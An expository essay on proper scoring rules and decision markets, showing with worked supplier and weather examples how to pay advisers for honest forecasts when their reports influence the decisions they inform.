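# Paying Advisers Whose Reports Influence the Decisions They Inform

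## How forecasts are paid for, and what changes when they guide a decision

Governments, firms and individuals often pay for advice from someone better informed. A town asks a weather forecaster about the coming weekend, a company asks a consultant which contractor to hire, and a bank uses a statistical model to estimate how likely a borrower is to repay. In the theory of such arrangements, the *principal* is the person or institution that receives the advice, makes the decision and pays. The *adviser*, human or AI, is better informed and sends a *report*, which may be a forecast ("a 30 per cent chance of rain on Saturday") or a recommendation ("book the hall"). The principal announces a *decision rule* beforehand, which specifies what the principal will do for each possible report, such as "hold the fair outdoors if the reported chance of rain is below one half".

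The principal cannot see what the adviser believes, so the principal can only choose a payment that makes an honest report the most profitable one. Statisticians worked out a complete solution to this problem between 1950 and 2007 for forecasts of events that neither party can influence. That solution can fail for several unrelated reasons once the report helps to decide what happens next.

### Proper scoring rules

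The first cases came from weather forecasting. According to Border's *Convexity and incentive design*, the practice of attaching rough probabilities to forecasts began with W. E. Cooke in Western Australia in 1905. A probability is hard to grade because a forecaster who gives rain a 60 per cent chance is neither right nor wrong if the day is dry. A scoring rule avoids this problem by setting in advance what the adviser earns for each combination of reported probability and outcome.

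An adviser reports a probability r that an event will happen, and y is 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. One natural scheme pays her for closeness, say 1 − |r − y|. If she privately believes that the chance of rain is 0.6, her average pay is 0.6r + 0.4(1 − r), or 0.4 + 0.2r, which is highest when r = 1. She earns 0.52 on average if she reports her true belief and 0.6 if she claims to be certain of rain, so the scheme rewards exaggeration. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, find that the "linear score" for continuous quantities looks reasonable but similarly rewards overstatement.

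A scoring rule is *proper* if an honest forecast earns at least as much on average as any other forecast, whatever the adviser believes. It is *strictly proper* if an honest forecast always earns more on average than any other. A flat fee is proper because lying can't raise it, but it gives the adviser no reason to be honest. A rule that pays 1 when the outcome the adviser called more likely occurs, and 0 otherwise, is also proper but not strictly proper, because an adviser who believes an outcome has a probability of 0.6 earns the same from reporting 0.51 as from reporting 0.99.

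The best-known strictly proper rule carries the name of Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. In the form for a single yes-or-no event, the Brier score is −(r − y)², the squared error with a minus sign. (Gneiting and Raftery add up the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every figure and leaves the incentives alone.) If the adviser believes the probability is p and reports r, her average score is

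−p(1 − r)² − (1 − p)r² = −p(1 − p) − (r − p)².

The term p(1 − p) reflects how uncertain the event is. Only (r − p)² depends on her report, and it is zero exactly when r = p. A false report therefore costs her (r − p)² on average.

When p = 0.6, as before, an honest report scores −0.16 if it rains and −0.36 if it does not, an average of −0.24. A report of 0.8 scores −0.04 if it rains and −0.64 if it does not, an average of −0.28. Exaggerating raises her score when it rains, but on average her loss on dry days outweighs that gain. The *honesty margin* against a false report is how much more an honest report earns on average, which here is 0.04.

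A proper rule with negative scores can still be used to pay real money because, as Border notes, it stays proper when the principal multiplies it by a positive constant and adds a fixed sum. A contract might pay $1,000 minus $1,000 times the squared error. The adviser never owes anything, and she expects $760 if she reports her true belief of 0.6, or $40 less if she reports 0.8. Her expected loss grows with the square of the lie, so reporting 0.61 loses her only ten cents.

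Other strictly proper rules penalise the same lie by different amounts. The logarithmic score, which the statistician I. J. Good analysed soon after Brier's article, pays the logarithm of the probability that the adviser gave to the actual outcome. Under this rule, an adviser who believes the probability is 0.6 but reports 0.8 lowers their expected payment by about 0.105 (using natural logarithms). An adviser who declares an event impossible faces an infinite loss if it happens.

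### The curve behind every proper score

There are infinitely many strictly proper rules, and a single theorem describes them all. We can plot the adviser's average pay against the adviser's belief p, which runs from 0 to 1. For any fixed report, such as 0.8, the graph is a straight line, because average pay is a probability-weighted mix of two fixed sums, one for rain and one for no rain. Each report has its own line. If the rule is proper, the line for the honest report is at least as high as any other at that belief. The honest adviser's average pay therefore follows the upper edge of all these lines, and such an edge is always *convex*, meaning that it bends upwards like the cross-section of a bowl. *Proper Scoring Rules and Prediction Markets* (Waggoner, 2017) gives this argument as a short proof.

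The construction also runs in the opposite direction. Choose any convex curve G. For each report r, draw the line that touches G at r, and pay the adviser the height of that line at p = 1 if the event happens and its height at p = 0 if it does not. With two outcomes the payments are

S(r, 1) = G(r) + (1 − r)G′(r) and S(r, 0) = G(r) − rG′(r),

where G′ is the slope of the curve (at a kink, any slope that keeps the line below the curve will serve). A convex curve never dips below its tangents, so the adviser cannot do better than to pick the tangent at her true belief. If the curve has no straight stretches, that choice is also her only best one, and the rule is strictly proper.

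The average loss from a false report is the gap, at the adviser's true belief, between the curve and its tangent at the reported probability. For the Brier score the curve is G(p) = p² − p, which has height −0.16 and slope 0.6 at a report of 0.8. At a true belief of 0.6, the tangent is at −0.28 and the curve is at −0.24, so the gap is the 0.04 found above. For the logarithmic score the gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure in information theory of how far one probability distribution is from another.

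John McCarthy published the result in 1956, without a proof according to Border. Hendrickson and Buehler (1971) generalised it using convex analysis in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters*, and Leonard Savage gave the version now often named after him in the same year. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), Gneiting and Raftery gave a complete characterisation in the 2007 journal version of their paper.

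Because the expected score is convex in the adviser's belief, the contract also rewards her for doing research. Suppose she starts with no idea whether it will rain, so that p = 0.5 and honest reporting earns −0.25 on average. Some research would move her belief to 0.9 or 0.1, with equal chances, and at either belief her expected score would be −0.09. The research is therefore worth 0.16 to her in expectation, or $160 under the contract above, and she will do it if it costs her less than that. McCarthy's 1956 paper, *Measures of the Value of Information*, already considered this incentive, and its weatherman could run experiments at his own expense.

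A proper score can also represent the losses of people who act on the forecast. Gneiting and Raftery describe an exact version of this link, due to Mark Schervish. Suppose each person in a crowd carries an umbrella when the reported chance of rain exceeds a personal threshold q. A person loses q by carrying it on a dry day and 1 − q by being caught without it, and the thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If it rains after a report of r, everyone with a threshold above r gets wet, and the average loss across the crowd is (1 − r)²/2. If it stays dry, everyone with a threshold below r has carried an umbrella unnecessarily, and the average loss is r²/2. Both are half the Brier penalty, so the Brier score suits a principal who does not know which decisions the forecast will serve. A principal who knows the relevant threshold can make the curve bend more sharply there, so that the adviser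 loses more expected pay by reporting a probability on the other side of the threshold from their true belief. But a rule with all its weight on a single threshold would no longer be strictly proper.

### What the theorem assumes

The argument depends on assumptions about the event and about the adviser, who must care only about her average score. If she dislikes risk and is paid by the Brier score, she will report a probability closer to one half than she believes, because a report of one half pays the same whatever happens. Economists can correct for this, at least when they know her attitude to risk. The problem arises whether or not anyone acts on the forecast.

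*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) points out that McCarthy explicitly assumed in 1956 that "neither the forecaster nor the [principal] can influence the predicted event". This rules out both an adviser who forecasts rain and can seed clouds, and a principal whose choice changes the event being forecast. The assumption matters more when the principal has a decision to make.

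Proper scores can also work for forecasts that guide decisions. In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled that the buyer in his model chose an action after hearing the forecast and earned a profit that depended on both the action and the weather. Proper scores still worked because the buyer's action, such as moving a picnic indoors, did not affect the weather. Everyone could also see the weather whatever the buyer did, and the weatherman had no stake in the buyer's choice.

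The adviser's average pay shows what such a case has going for it:

p · S(r, 1) + (1 − p) · S(r, 0).

Her report r appears in this expression only inside the score S. The probability p is her belief about the world, her report does not affect the outcome, and she has no other income that depends on r. The theorem requires all of these conditions. When a report guides a decision, r can also enter the calculation in four other places.

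### Four ways in which a decision breaks the result

The adviser may care what the principal decides. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park if rain looks unlikely and in a private banquet hall otherwise, and a weather forecaster who is related to the hall's owner. Suppose the mayor switches to the hall at a reported chance of one half, and the forecaster believes the chance is 0.4. Under the $1,000 contract, a report of 0.51 costs him about $12 on average, so any larger kickback makes the lie worthwhile. An adviser's *stake* is what he gains or loses from the decision itself, apart from payment for the report. The score remains proper, but the formula for his total earnings now has an extra term for the stake, which depends on r through the mayor's choice.

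Even an adviser with no stake in the decision may not be graded on the whole report. Suppose a recruiter gives a manager the chances that each of two applicants would stay in the job for a year, and the manager hires the one with the better odds. A year later the manager can check that forecast, but not the one for the other applicant, who never worked there. The recruiter's report therefore affects which forecast is graded, and so which p enters the average. Boutilier's mayor doesn't have this problem, since it rains or stays dry over the park wherever the ceremony takes place. Boutilier credits Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm with the first formal treatment of principals who act on such forecasts.

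A forecast can change the event it predicts. When a radio station predicts heavy traffic on a bridge, drivers choose another route and the bridge stays clear; Boeken and colleagues use traffic as one of their cases. The probability p of a jam is then a function of the report r, so there is no single chance of a jam for the adviser to report before she has spoken. In some situations, every forecast she could issue would prove wrong once people reacted to it. Neither bias nor missing data causes this problem, since drivers may have no link to the adviser and everyone can see whether the bridge was jammed.

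A report can also change how it is graded without changing the event it predicts. Suppose a consultant predicts that a training course will "improve teamwork". Six months later, the manager who must judge whether it did rereads the consultant's report to see what to look for. The *evaluation label* is whatever fact or judgement the principal uses to grade a report for payment, and here the consultant has helped to shape it. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026), a theoretical preprint that reports no field test, holds that a report may serve as evidence for the decision but "must not write its own answer key". It focuses on language models that read several providers' reports, choose one of them, and later rule on whether the work succeeded. In the formula, a label that depends on r replaces y. A strictly proper score does not prevent this, because it pays for agreement with the label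 regardless of how the label was produced.

These faults can occur together, and fixing one may not fix another. Buying out the forecaster's interest in the banquet hall would make him neutral about the venue. Making the recruiter neutral would not solve her problem, because her forecast about the rejected applicant would still go ungraded.

### A firm choosing between two suppliers

We can work through most of these problems with a small numerical example. A firm needs a shipment of parts by a fixed date and can order from supplier A or supplier B. It hires an adviser who knows both companies. She privately believes that A would deliver on time with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.1. She reports a probability for each, r_A and r_B, and the firm's announced decision rule is to order from the supplier with the higher reported probability. If she reports honestly, the firm orders from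 A. If she misreports so that r_B is higher, the firm orders from B, and its chance of getting the parts on time falls from 0.6 to 0.1.

Suppose first that the firm could observe both deliveries, for instance by placing a trial order with each supplier, and paid the adviser the Brier score on both forecasts. To steer the firm to B, she would have to report a higher chance for B than for A. She would lose least by reporting both chances as about 0.35, with B's very slightly higher, which would lower her expected payment by about 0.25² + 0.25², or 0.125. If she had no stake in the choice, she would have no reason to accept that loss and would report honestly.

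Real purchases are seldom this simple. The adviser may own shares in B. A supplier that hears it has a poor forecast may add drivers and deliver early. The manager who decides whether a half-complete shipment counts as "on time" may have seen the adviser's report. Even if none of this applies, the firm will normally place one order with one supplier and never learn what the other would have done.

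## Scoring forecasts when only the chosen option is tried

A firm that places only one order might pay the adviser the Brier score on her forecast for the supplier it uses and ignore her other forecast. The economist Robin Hanson suggested a similar rule in 1999 when he proposed *decision markets*, in which people bet on the result of each option, the principal then picks one, and bets on the others are void. Under the firm's rule, as with the recruiter's two applicants, the adviser's report determines which of her forecasts the firm grades.

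Suppose the adviser owns no shares in B and cares only about her fee. If she reports her true beliefs, 0.6 for A and 0.1 for B, the firm orders from A and her average score is −0.6 × 0.4, or −0.24. If she reports 0.05 for A and leaves B at 0.1, the firm orders from B, and her average score is −0.1 × 0.9, or −0.09, on a forecast she believes. Lying about A raises her average score by 0.15, which is worth $150 under the $1,000 contract, so the honesty margin against this lie is negative. B will probably deliver late, as she predicted, so she will look like a good forecaster, and the firm can't check her report on A because it never orders from A.

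The average Brier loss on an honest forecast p is p(1 − p), which is largest at one half and shrinks towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1. An adviser graded only on the chosen option therefore gains by steering the principal to whichever option she can predict best, even if she has no liking for that option. A supplier that is nearly certain to fail is as good for her score as one that is nearly certain to succeed.

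### What Othman and Sandholm proved

Othman and Sandholm (2010), in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets*, studied a principal who asks one adviser for each option's chance of success and takes the option with the highest. Their results depend on two definitions of a good incentive, which Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, extended to other decision rules. A payment rule is *strictly proper* for a decision rule if true beliefs about every option earn more on average than any other report. It is *quasi-strictly proper* if honesty earns at least as much as any other report, and strictly more than any report that misstates the chances of an option the principal might take after reading it. The second definition tolerates false statements about options that the report itself rules out. (Chen and Kash had to amend Othman and Sandholm's wording, which the pair's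 own payment rule violated when two options were tied.)

If the decision rule always picks one option with certainty, no payment rule is strictly proper for it. Suppose two advisers both give A a 0.6 chance, but the first gives B 0.1 and the second gives B 0.3. The firm orders from A after either honest report, so B's true chance doesn't affect the payment for either one. Since the advisers agree about A, whichever report pays the first adviser more also pays the second adviser more. Strict properness would require each adviser to earn more from her own report than from the other's, which is therefore impossible.

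Quasi-strict properness is possible, but Othman and Sandholm showed that no symmetric scoring rule achieves it when the principal takes the option with the highest forecast. A scoring rule is symmetric if it pays the same for a success after a report of r as for a failure after a report of 1 − r. The Brier and logarithmic scores are both symmetric.

The supplier example proves the result. Let h(p) be an honest adviser's average pay when the chosen option has a chance p of success. Under a symmetric rule, h(p) = h(1 − p). The rule must also make her honest about the option the firm takes, so h must be convex with no straight stretches, like the curves behind the strictly proper scores above. Such a symmetric curve is lowest at one half and rises towards each end. Hence h(0.1) = h(0.9) > h(0.6), and the adviser earns more on average by steering the firm to B.

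A curve that rises all the way from 0 to 1 avoids this. Othman and Sandholm's rule pays 2r − r² if the chosen option succeeds and −r² if it fails, which is the Brier score plus a bonus of 1 for success. An honest adviser expects p² under this rule, or 0.36 if the firm orders from A and 0.01 if it orders from B. The bonus works like a share of the result, a form of payment the next section examines. But she could still report 0.3 for B without losing anything, which matters if the firm wants to know how good its second choice is, perhaps because A might go bankrupt.

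Even this solution fails with several advisers. In a decision market run with a scoring rule, advisers take turns revising a set of public forecasts, and the principal pays each the score of her revision minus the score of the forecast she replaced. Othman and Sandholm showed that under "take the highest" no scoring rule gives these advisers a reliable incentive to be honest. In their example, the public forecasts for two options are 0.8 and 0.3, and an adviser believes the true chances are 0.8 and 0.75. If she corrects the second forecast to 0.75, the principal still takes the first option, whose forecast she did not change, and she earns nothing. If she raises it to 0.81, the principal takes the second option and pays her for the improvement on 0.3. Her expected gain is 0.45² − 0.06², or about 0.20 (Chen and Kash give about 0.15 when they retell the example).

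The manipulation is also safe for her, because she earns nothing if a later trader moves the principal back to the first option. A later trader with the same beliefs gains nothing by correcting the forecast, so the market can stay at 0.81. Chen and Kash considered paying each trader for her own forecast without subtracting the score of the previous one. This restores the incentive to be honest, but the principal then pays repeatedly for the same information, and its costs grow with the number of traders it pays this way.

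### Giving every option a chance

A year after Othman and Sandholm's paper, Chen, Kash and colleagues found a solution in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*. The principal gives every option some positive probability of being chosen, then divides the adviser's score by the probability of choosing the option it took.

Let φ_A and φ_B be the probabilities with which the firm orders from each supplier after reading the report, and let s be any strictly proper score. If the firm orders from A, it pays the adviser s(r_A, y_A)/φ_A, where y_A is 1 if A delivers on time and 0 otherwise. If it orders from B, it pays s(r_B, y_B)/φ_B. Writing E for the average under her true beliefs, she expects

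φ_A · E[s(r_A, y_A)]/φ_A + φ_B · E[s(r_B, y_B)]/φ_B = E[s(r_A, y_A)] + E[s(r_B, y_B)].

The probabilities cancel, so her expected pay is the same as if the firm placed trial orders with both suppliers and graded both forecasts. Her report can still change φ_A and φ_B, and will if the firm favours the supplier with the higher forecast, but those changes no longer affect her expected pay. She therefore expects to earn the most by making each forecast honestly.

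*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014), a longer treatment of the same scheme, compares the principal to an overworked teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question per exam. If students know which questions the assistant is likely to pick, they will neglect the others. But if every question has some chance of being picked, and the assistant gives the marked question more weight the less likely it was to be picked, each student's expected grade is the same as if the assistant had marked everything.

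Suppose the firm orders from the supplier with the higher forecast with probability 0.95 and from the other with probability 0.05. An honest adviser expects to score −0.24 on A and −0.09 on B, a total of −0.33. If she reports 0.05 for A, the firm will usually order from B, but 5 per cent of the time it will order from A and multiply her score by 20. Her expected score on A falls by (0.6 − 0.05)², or 0.3025, and her expected score on B stays the same, so she now loses by a lie that used to gain her 0.15. Any lie that steers the firm to B would lower her expected total by at least about 0.125, as it did with trial orders.

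The firm orders from A 95 per cent of the time, with a 0.6 chance of timely delivery, and from B otherwise, with a 0.1 chance. Its overall chance of timely delivery is 0.575, which is 0.025 lower than if it always ordered from A.

### Why a cleverer formula does not avoid the lottery

Chen and colleagues also proved that this randomisation is necessary in a decision market. A strictly proper scoring rule exists if and only if the decision rule always gives every option a positive probability of being chosen.

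Chen and Kash's theorem for a single adviser has a geometric interpretation. For an ordinary forecast, an honest adviser's expected pay follows a convex curve. For two suppliers, it follows a convex surface above a square, with A's chance along one side and B's along the other. Where the firm will certainly order from A, B's chance cannot affect the adviser's pay, so the surface must be level in that direction, and she loses nothing by misreporting B's chance there. The surface can curve in every direction only if the firm might try either supplier. Frongillo and Kash (2012), in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*, derived the same theorem as a special case of a general result that also covers auctions and ordinary scoring rules.

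There is a small exception for a single adviser. Chen and Kash found a strictly proper score for a principal who takes each option with a probability proportional to its forecast, and so never takes an option with a forecast of exactly zero. With two suppliers, the score pays 2(r_A + r_B) − r_A² − r_B² if the delivery is on time and −r_A² − r_B² if it is late, so every payment is between −2 and 2. In the example, however, the firm would order from B one time in seven, which lowers its chance of timely delivery by about 0.07. Chen and colleagues proved that such exceptions are always isolated, because any report that rules out an option is arbitrarily close to another that leaves every option possible. They doubt that the exception has much practical use.

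The same rule also fails when there are several forecasters. Suppose the public forecasts are 0.8 and 0.7, and a trader arrives who agrees with both. Chen and Kash calculate that her most profitable move is to change them both to 0.75. This erases the difference the principal needed to know about, and the next trader has no reason to restore it. A market therefore needs both random choice and payments that make each trader's expected score independent of the final choice. Dividing the score by the probability of choosing the option that was tried meets the second requirement.

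### The price of rarely choosing the worse option

The firm would like to order from B as rarely as possible. But when it does order from B, it multiplies the adviser's score by one divided by the probability of choosing B, so the multiplier grows as that probability falls. If the firm divides each payment under the $1,000 contract by the probability it had assigned to the chosen supplier, it pays an average of $1,670 for an honest report, and the largest possible payment is much bigger.

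| Chance of ordering from the supplier with the lower forecast | Reduction in the chance of timely delivery | Multiplier on a score for that supplier | Largest possible payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | $2,000 |
| 0.05 | 0.025 | 20 | $20,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 100 | $100,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 1,000 | $1,000,000 |

Chen and colleagues state the general result that a strictly proper decision market has an unbounded worst-case loss for the principal if the probability of choosing some option can come arbitrarily close to zero. The firm could bring the maximum in the second row back to $1,000 by dividing every payment by 20. Honesty would still pay the adviser best, but lying about A would cost her only about $15 instead of $302.50, and she might not bother to research the suppliers at all.

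Chen and colleagues suggest how a principal with a fixed budget can set the probability of choosing each option. For each option, the principal takes the largest payment it might owe, before dividing by the option's probability, and divides it by the budget. The result is the lowest probability the principal can afford to give that option. The best option gets all the remaining probability. Suppose the firm can pay at most $10,000. After an honest report, its largest undivided payment for B is $990, which it would owe if B delivered late. It must therefore order from B with a probability of at least 0.099, which lowers its overall chance of timely delivery to about 0.55.

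The adviser's income also becomes much more variable. With the 0.95 and 0.05 rule, an honest adviser usually receives between $674 and $884, but $19,800 if the firm orders from B and B delivers late. Because the probabilities cancel, honesty still maximizes her average pay. But if she dislikes risk, she may value the rare large payments at much less than they add to that average, and then her incentive to be honest about B is weaker than the formula suggests.

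### Whether the adviser will believe the lottery

The scheme works only if the adviser believes that the firm will order from B when the lottery selects it. By then the firm has read her report and knows that A is much better, so it has two strong reasons to ignore the result. Ordering from B instead of A lowers its chance of timely delivery from 0.6 to 0.1 and raises the average amount it must pay her from $800 to $18,200.

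If the adviser expects the firm to do so, the scheme fails, because she would know that the firm always orders from the supplier with the higher forecast and grades only that forecast. Reporting 0.05 for A would again pay her more.

The principal must therefore be able to commit in advance to taking an option it knows to be worse. Chen and colleagues point out that it can choose any probabilities after reading the forecasts, provided that none is zero and that it uses the true ones to calculate the payment. A public draw would make cheating easier to detect, but it would not make the worse option more attractive. Chen and colleagues give the example of a manager who must sometimes hire the slower of two developers, which they call "simply not credible behavior". Wang's doctoral thesis, *Decision Markets Implementations* (2023), describes a doctor choosing between two treatments on the advice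 of specialists. Giving a patient the treatment that the specialists expect to work less well, so that the doctor can grade their forecasts, appears unethical.

The size of the decision matters too. If timely delivery is worth $1 million to the firm, lowering its probability by 0.025 costs the firm $25,000 on average, about fifteen times the adviser's expected fee. Random choice is easier to accept when the principal makes many small decisions and one poor choice does little harm. One of Wang's examples is a new shopping website that asks larger companies which product to show each customer and pays them according to whether the customer buys it. Such a site may want to show some products at random anyway, to find out how well they sell.

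Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, simulated repeated choices of this kind. In each round a principal chose among several options, and learning programs, each with its own private information, supplied the forecasts. The programs learned from payments under a strictly proper decision score. According to Wang's thesis, they performed about as well as a central system with direct access to all the information. In another simulation the principal always took the option with the highest forecast. Three programs learned to distort their reports, yet the combined forecast was accurate, which Wang calls surprising. No theorem guarantees that distortions will offset each other in other settings.

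### Trading securities instead of reporting probabilities

People used to financial markets may find it easier to buy and sell than to state a probability for every option. In an ordinary prediction market, they can buy a security that pays $1 if an event happens, and a price of 30 cents suggests a 30 per cent chance. In *Securities Based Decision Markets*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2021) adapted this to decisions by using securities that pay out only if the principal takes a particular option and a particular result follows. They proved that traders have the same expected earnings as under the score of Chen and colleagues if and only if a winning security pays $1 divided by the probability with which the principal chose that option.

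With the firm's probabilities, a winning security on timely delivery by B would pay $20, and one on A would pay about $1.05. A trader who thinks B has a 0.1 chance of delivering on time expects the B security to pay 0.05 × 0.1 × $20, or 10 cents, so the price still matches the probability.

Traders earn the same on average under the two designs, but individual results differ. In the securities market, traders pay for everything at the start and lose what they spent on options the principal does not take, whereas under Hanson's proposal those bets would be void. Paying at the start covers a trader's greatest possible loss, so the principal never has to collect a debt from a forecaster who did badly. Chen and colleagues had listed the lack of a natural contract of this kind as a practical obstacle to their scheme.

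The principal still has to choose at random. Traders do not need to know the probabilities when they trade, but they must trust that every option has some chance of being chosen. The principal also faces large payments when it takes an unlikely option. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) proposes insurance that passes this risk to a third party, who would have to be indifferent to risk.

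### Forecasting a signal that does not depend on the choice

Wang's thesis also proposes a way for the principal to take the best option every time. The principal asks the adviser to forecast a *proxy*, another fact that is statistically related to an option's success and that the principal will see whichever option it chooses. Because the proxy does not depend on the decision, an ordinary strictly proper score is enough to reward an honest forecast.

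Suppose the firm has both suppliers' warehouses inspected and keeps the results sealed. It knows from past orders that a supplier who would deliver on time passes with probability 0.9, and one who would deliver late passes with probability 0.2. The adviser thinks A has a 0.6 chance of delivering on time, so she should forecast that A will pass with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.62. She gives B a 0.1 chance, so her forecast for B should be 0.27. The firm pays her the Brier score on both inspections and converts her forecasts back into delivery chances. It can then order from A without randomizing its choice.

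The principal needs a suitable signal for this and must know how it relates to the outcome. The adviser must not see the signal before she reports. The weaker the relationship between the signal and the outcome, the weaker her incentive to report honestly. In the inspection example, an adviser who wanted to make A's chance of timely delivery look like 0.05 would have to forecast a pass with probability 0.235 instead of 0.62. This would cost her about 0.148, roughly half of what the same lie costs when the firm grades deliveries. If the inspection result were unrelated to delivery, the lie would cost her nothing.

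The adviser may also know things that affect delivery but not the proxy. She might know that A's drivers plan to strike next month, even though A's warehouse may still pass the inspection. The firm would then convert her honest forecast of the inspection into too high a chance of timely delivery, and it might order from the wrong supplier even though she answered its questions truthfully.

Wang describes two variations for a principal with no signal of its own. In one, another adviser's information serves as the proxy, and in the other, the principal grades two advisers by comparing their reports with each other, a technique known as *peer prediction*. In Wang's simulations, the decisions were about as good as those of a statistical model with access to everyone's information. These simulations again used learning programs, so they don't show how human advisers would respond to a contract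 that pays them to predict something other than the result the principal cares about.

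## Paying for a recommendation with a share of the result

Many principals do not need a forecast for every option. The firm may only want to know which supplier to use and how likely that supplier is to deliver on time. It can ask the adviser for one recommendation and one forecast, and follow the recommendation without a lottery. Chen and colleagues showed that a payment scheme can lead a single adviser to recommend the option the principal would prefer, for a broad class of preferences. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, worked out the general form of such schemes for a principal who wants the highest average result.

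Even if the firm asks for less, the adviser's pay has to rise with the firm's own result. If the firm paid her the Brier score on the single forecast, she would still recommend B, because B is easier to predict. Tying her pay to the result restricts what else the firm can reward.

### What the principal can find out

Let y be the principal's result, measured in whatever the principal wants more of, such as profit. Suppose a company that cares only about average profit is choosing between two advertising campaigns. One will earn $50,000 for certain, and the other is equally likely to earn nothing or $100,000. Both earn $50,000 on average, so the company is indifferent between them.

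The adviser must then expect the same pay from either campaign. If the safe campaign paid her more, it would still pay her more when its profit was $49,900, and she would recommend the worse campaign. The same problem arises in reverse if the risky one paid her more. Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that the principal can give her a strict incentive to be honest about which option is best and its average result, but not about the rest of her forecast for that option. She could describe the risky campaign as very likely to earn about $50,000, with a small chance of either extreme, and lose nothing on average. The principal can still penalize her for calling an outcome impossible if it then happens. A company that also wants to know its chance of earning nothing can't pay for that information in this way.

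The restriction doesn't matter for the suppliers. A delivery is either on time or late, so the average result is the probability that it's on time.

In a preprint, Boeken and colleagues prove an exception for principals who know that their options are well separated. Suppose the company pays the adviser a tenth of the profit and knows that the average profits of any two campaigns differ by more than $5,000. Recommending the worse campaign would cost her more than $500. The company can therefore add a strictly proper score worth between $0 and $500 for her full forecast of the recommended campaign without giving her a reason to recommend the worse one. The preprint reports no field test, and the company has to know the size of the gap before it hears the advice, which it often won't.

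### From the average result to a share

The same argument determines the payment formula. Suppose the adviser reports that the recommended option has an average result of m, and the actual result is y. For any m, her pay must be a straight line in y. If it curved upwards, she would earn more on average from a gamble than from a safe option with the same average result, and if it curved downwards, she would earn less. The line also cannot slope down, or she would earn more from worse results.

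Each report therefore has its own line, as it did for ordinary proper scores, and an honest adviser's average pay follows the upper edge of all these lines. If G is that edge, the line for a report of m touches it at m, so the payment is

G(m) + G′(m)(y − m).

G must be convex, so that the adviser earns the most by reporting m honestly, and it must never decrease, so that she never earns less for recommending a better option. Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that, apart from some edge cases, a scheme is proper exactly when it has this form. If G is strictly increasing, the adviser strictly prefers to recommend the best option. If G is also strictly convex, she strictly prefers to report that option's value honestly.

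The Brier score fails because its curve falls until the forecast reaches one half. Othman and Sandholm's rule for two outcomes has the required form, with G(m) = m².

### The supplier example as a purchase of shares

Halving that curve to G(m) = m²/2 simplifies the arithmetic. Its slope is m, so the payment is my − m²/2. If the adviser recommends A and reports m, her expected pay is 0.6m − m²/2, which reaches its maximum of 0.18 at m = 0.6. If she recommends B, her best report is 0.1, which gives her expected pay of 0.005. Exaggerating A's chance to 0.8 would lower her expected pay from 0.18 to 0.16.

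We can also describe this as a sale of shares. Suppose the firm sells the adviser up to 1,000 shares, each of which pays $1 if the recommended supplier delivers on time. The first share costs a tenth of a cent, and each further share costs a tenth of a cent more than the one before. If she recommends A, a share is worth 60 cents to her, so she buys 600 for about $180. She expects them to pay $360, which leaves a profit of about $180. If she recommends B, a share is worth only 10 cents to her, so she buys 100 and expects a profit of about $5. The firm can infer what she believes from the number she buys, and owning the shares makes her want the better supplier.

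A principal who wants only the recommendation can give the adviser a fixed share of the result, which makes G a straight line. The adviser will then name the best option, but she has no reason to report its value accurately because her pay does not depend on m. A sales commission is different because it pays when the client buys, whether or not the purchase turns out well.

The curve m²/2 is safe only if average results cannot be negative. Its slope is negative below zero, which in effect lets the adviser short-sell the project and gain when it loses money. An option with an average result of −1 would earn her 0.5, while one with an average of 0.5 would earn her only 0.125. Oesterheld and Conitzer's condition on the slope rules out short-selling, so an adviser who expects a loss can do no more than decline to buy a share.

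Their scheme also covers a principal who will learn something privately before deciding. For example, the firm might be about to receive a credit report on A. The adviser can recommend one supplier if the report is good and another if it is bad, and for each case buy separate shares that pay only if that case arises. The firm can also pay her an ordinary proper score for predicting the credit report, since she can't influence it.

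### The same formula in training a language model

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used an equivalent rule to train a language model. The model gave an answer, which corresponds to the recommendation, and a confidence q. Its reward was y − (q − y)², where y is 1 if the answer was correct and 0 otherwise. This equals 2qy − q², which is the share payment with G(m) = m².

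The researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 20,000 questions that required it to combine facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. It answered 62.1 per cent of test questions correctly, against 63.0 per cent for a version rewarded only for correct answers. Its *calibration error*, the average gap between stated confidence and the proportion of correct answers, was 0.03, against 0.37 for the other version. On six other sets of questions, the errors were 0.21 and 0.46. Calibration therefore improved with little loss of accuracy. However, the researchers could immediately grade every training answer against a known solution, which few principals can do with advice.

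Damani and colleagues also note that the logarithmic score cannot replace the Brier score here. An answer with a 0.6 chance of being correct would earn about −0.07 on average, less than the 0 earned by a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence. The expected reward falls before it rises as the chance of being correct increases, so it breaks the condition on the slope.

### Whether the research is worth doing

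So far we have assumed that the adviser already knows the chances. Usually she has to work to find them out, and the principal can't see how hard she worked or check what she found. Economists call this *delegated expertise*, the title of an article by Demski and Sappington (1987). In Osband's version, *Optimal Forecasting Incentives* (1989), a forecaster of unknown skill can buy extra precision at a constant cost per unit, and the principal tries to minimise its planning losses plus its payments. Osband found that letting forecasters reveal their skill by choosing among contracts was usually worth much less than making them compete.

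Suppose the adviser could learn for certain whether A will deliver on time by visiting its factory. If she learns that A will be late, she will recommend B, which has a 0.1 chance of delivering on time. The visit raises the firm's chance of timely delivery from 0.6 to 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 0.64. If timely delivery is worth $1 million, the firm gains $40,000 on average, so it would want her to make the visit if it costs less than that.

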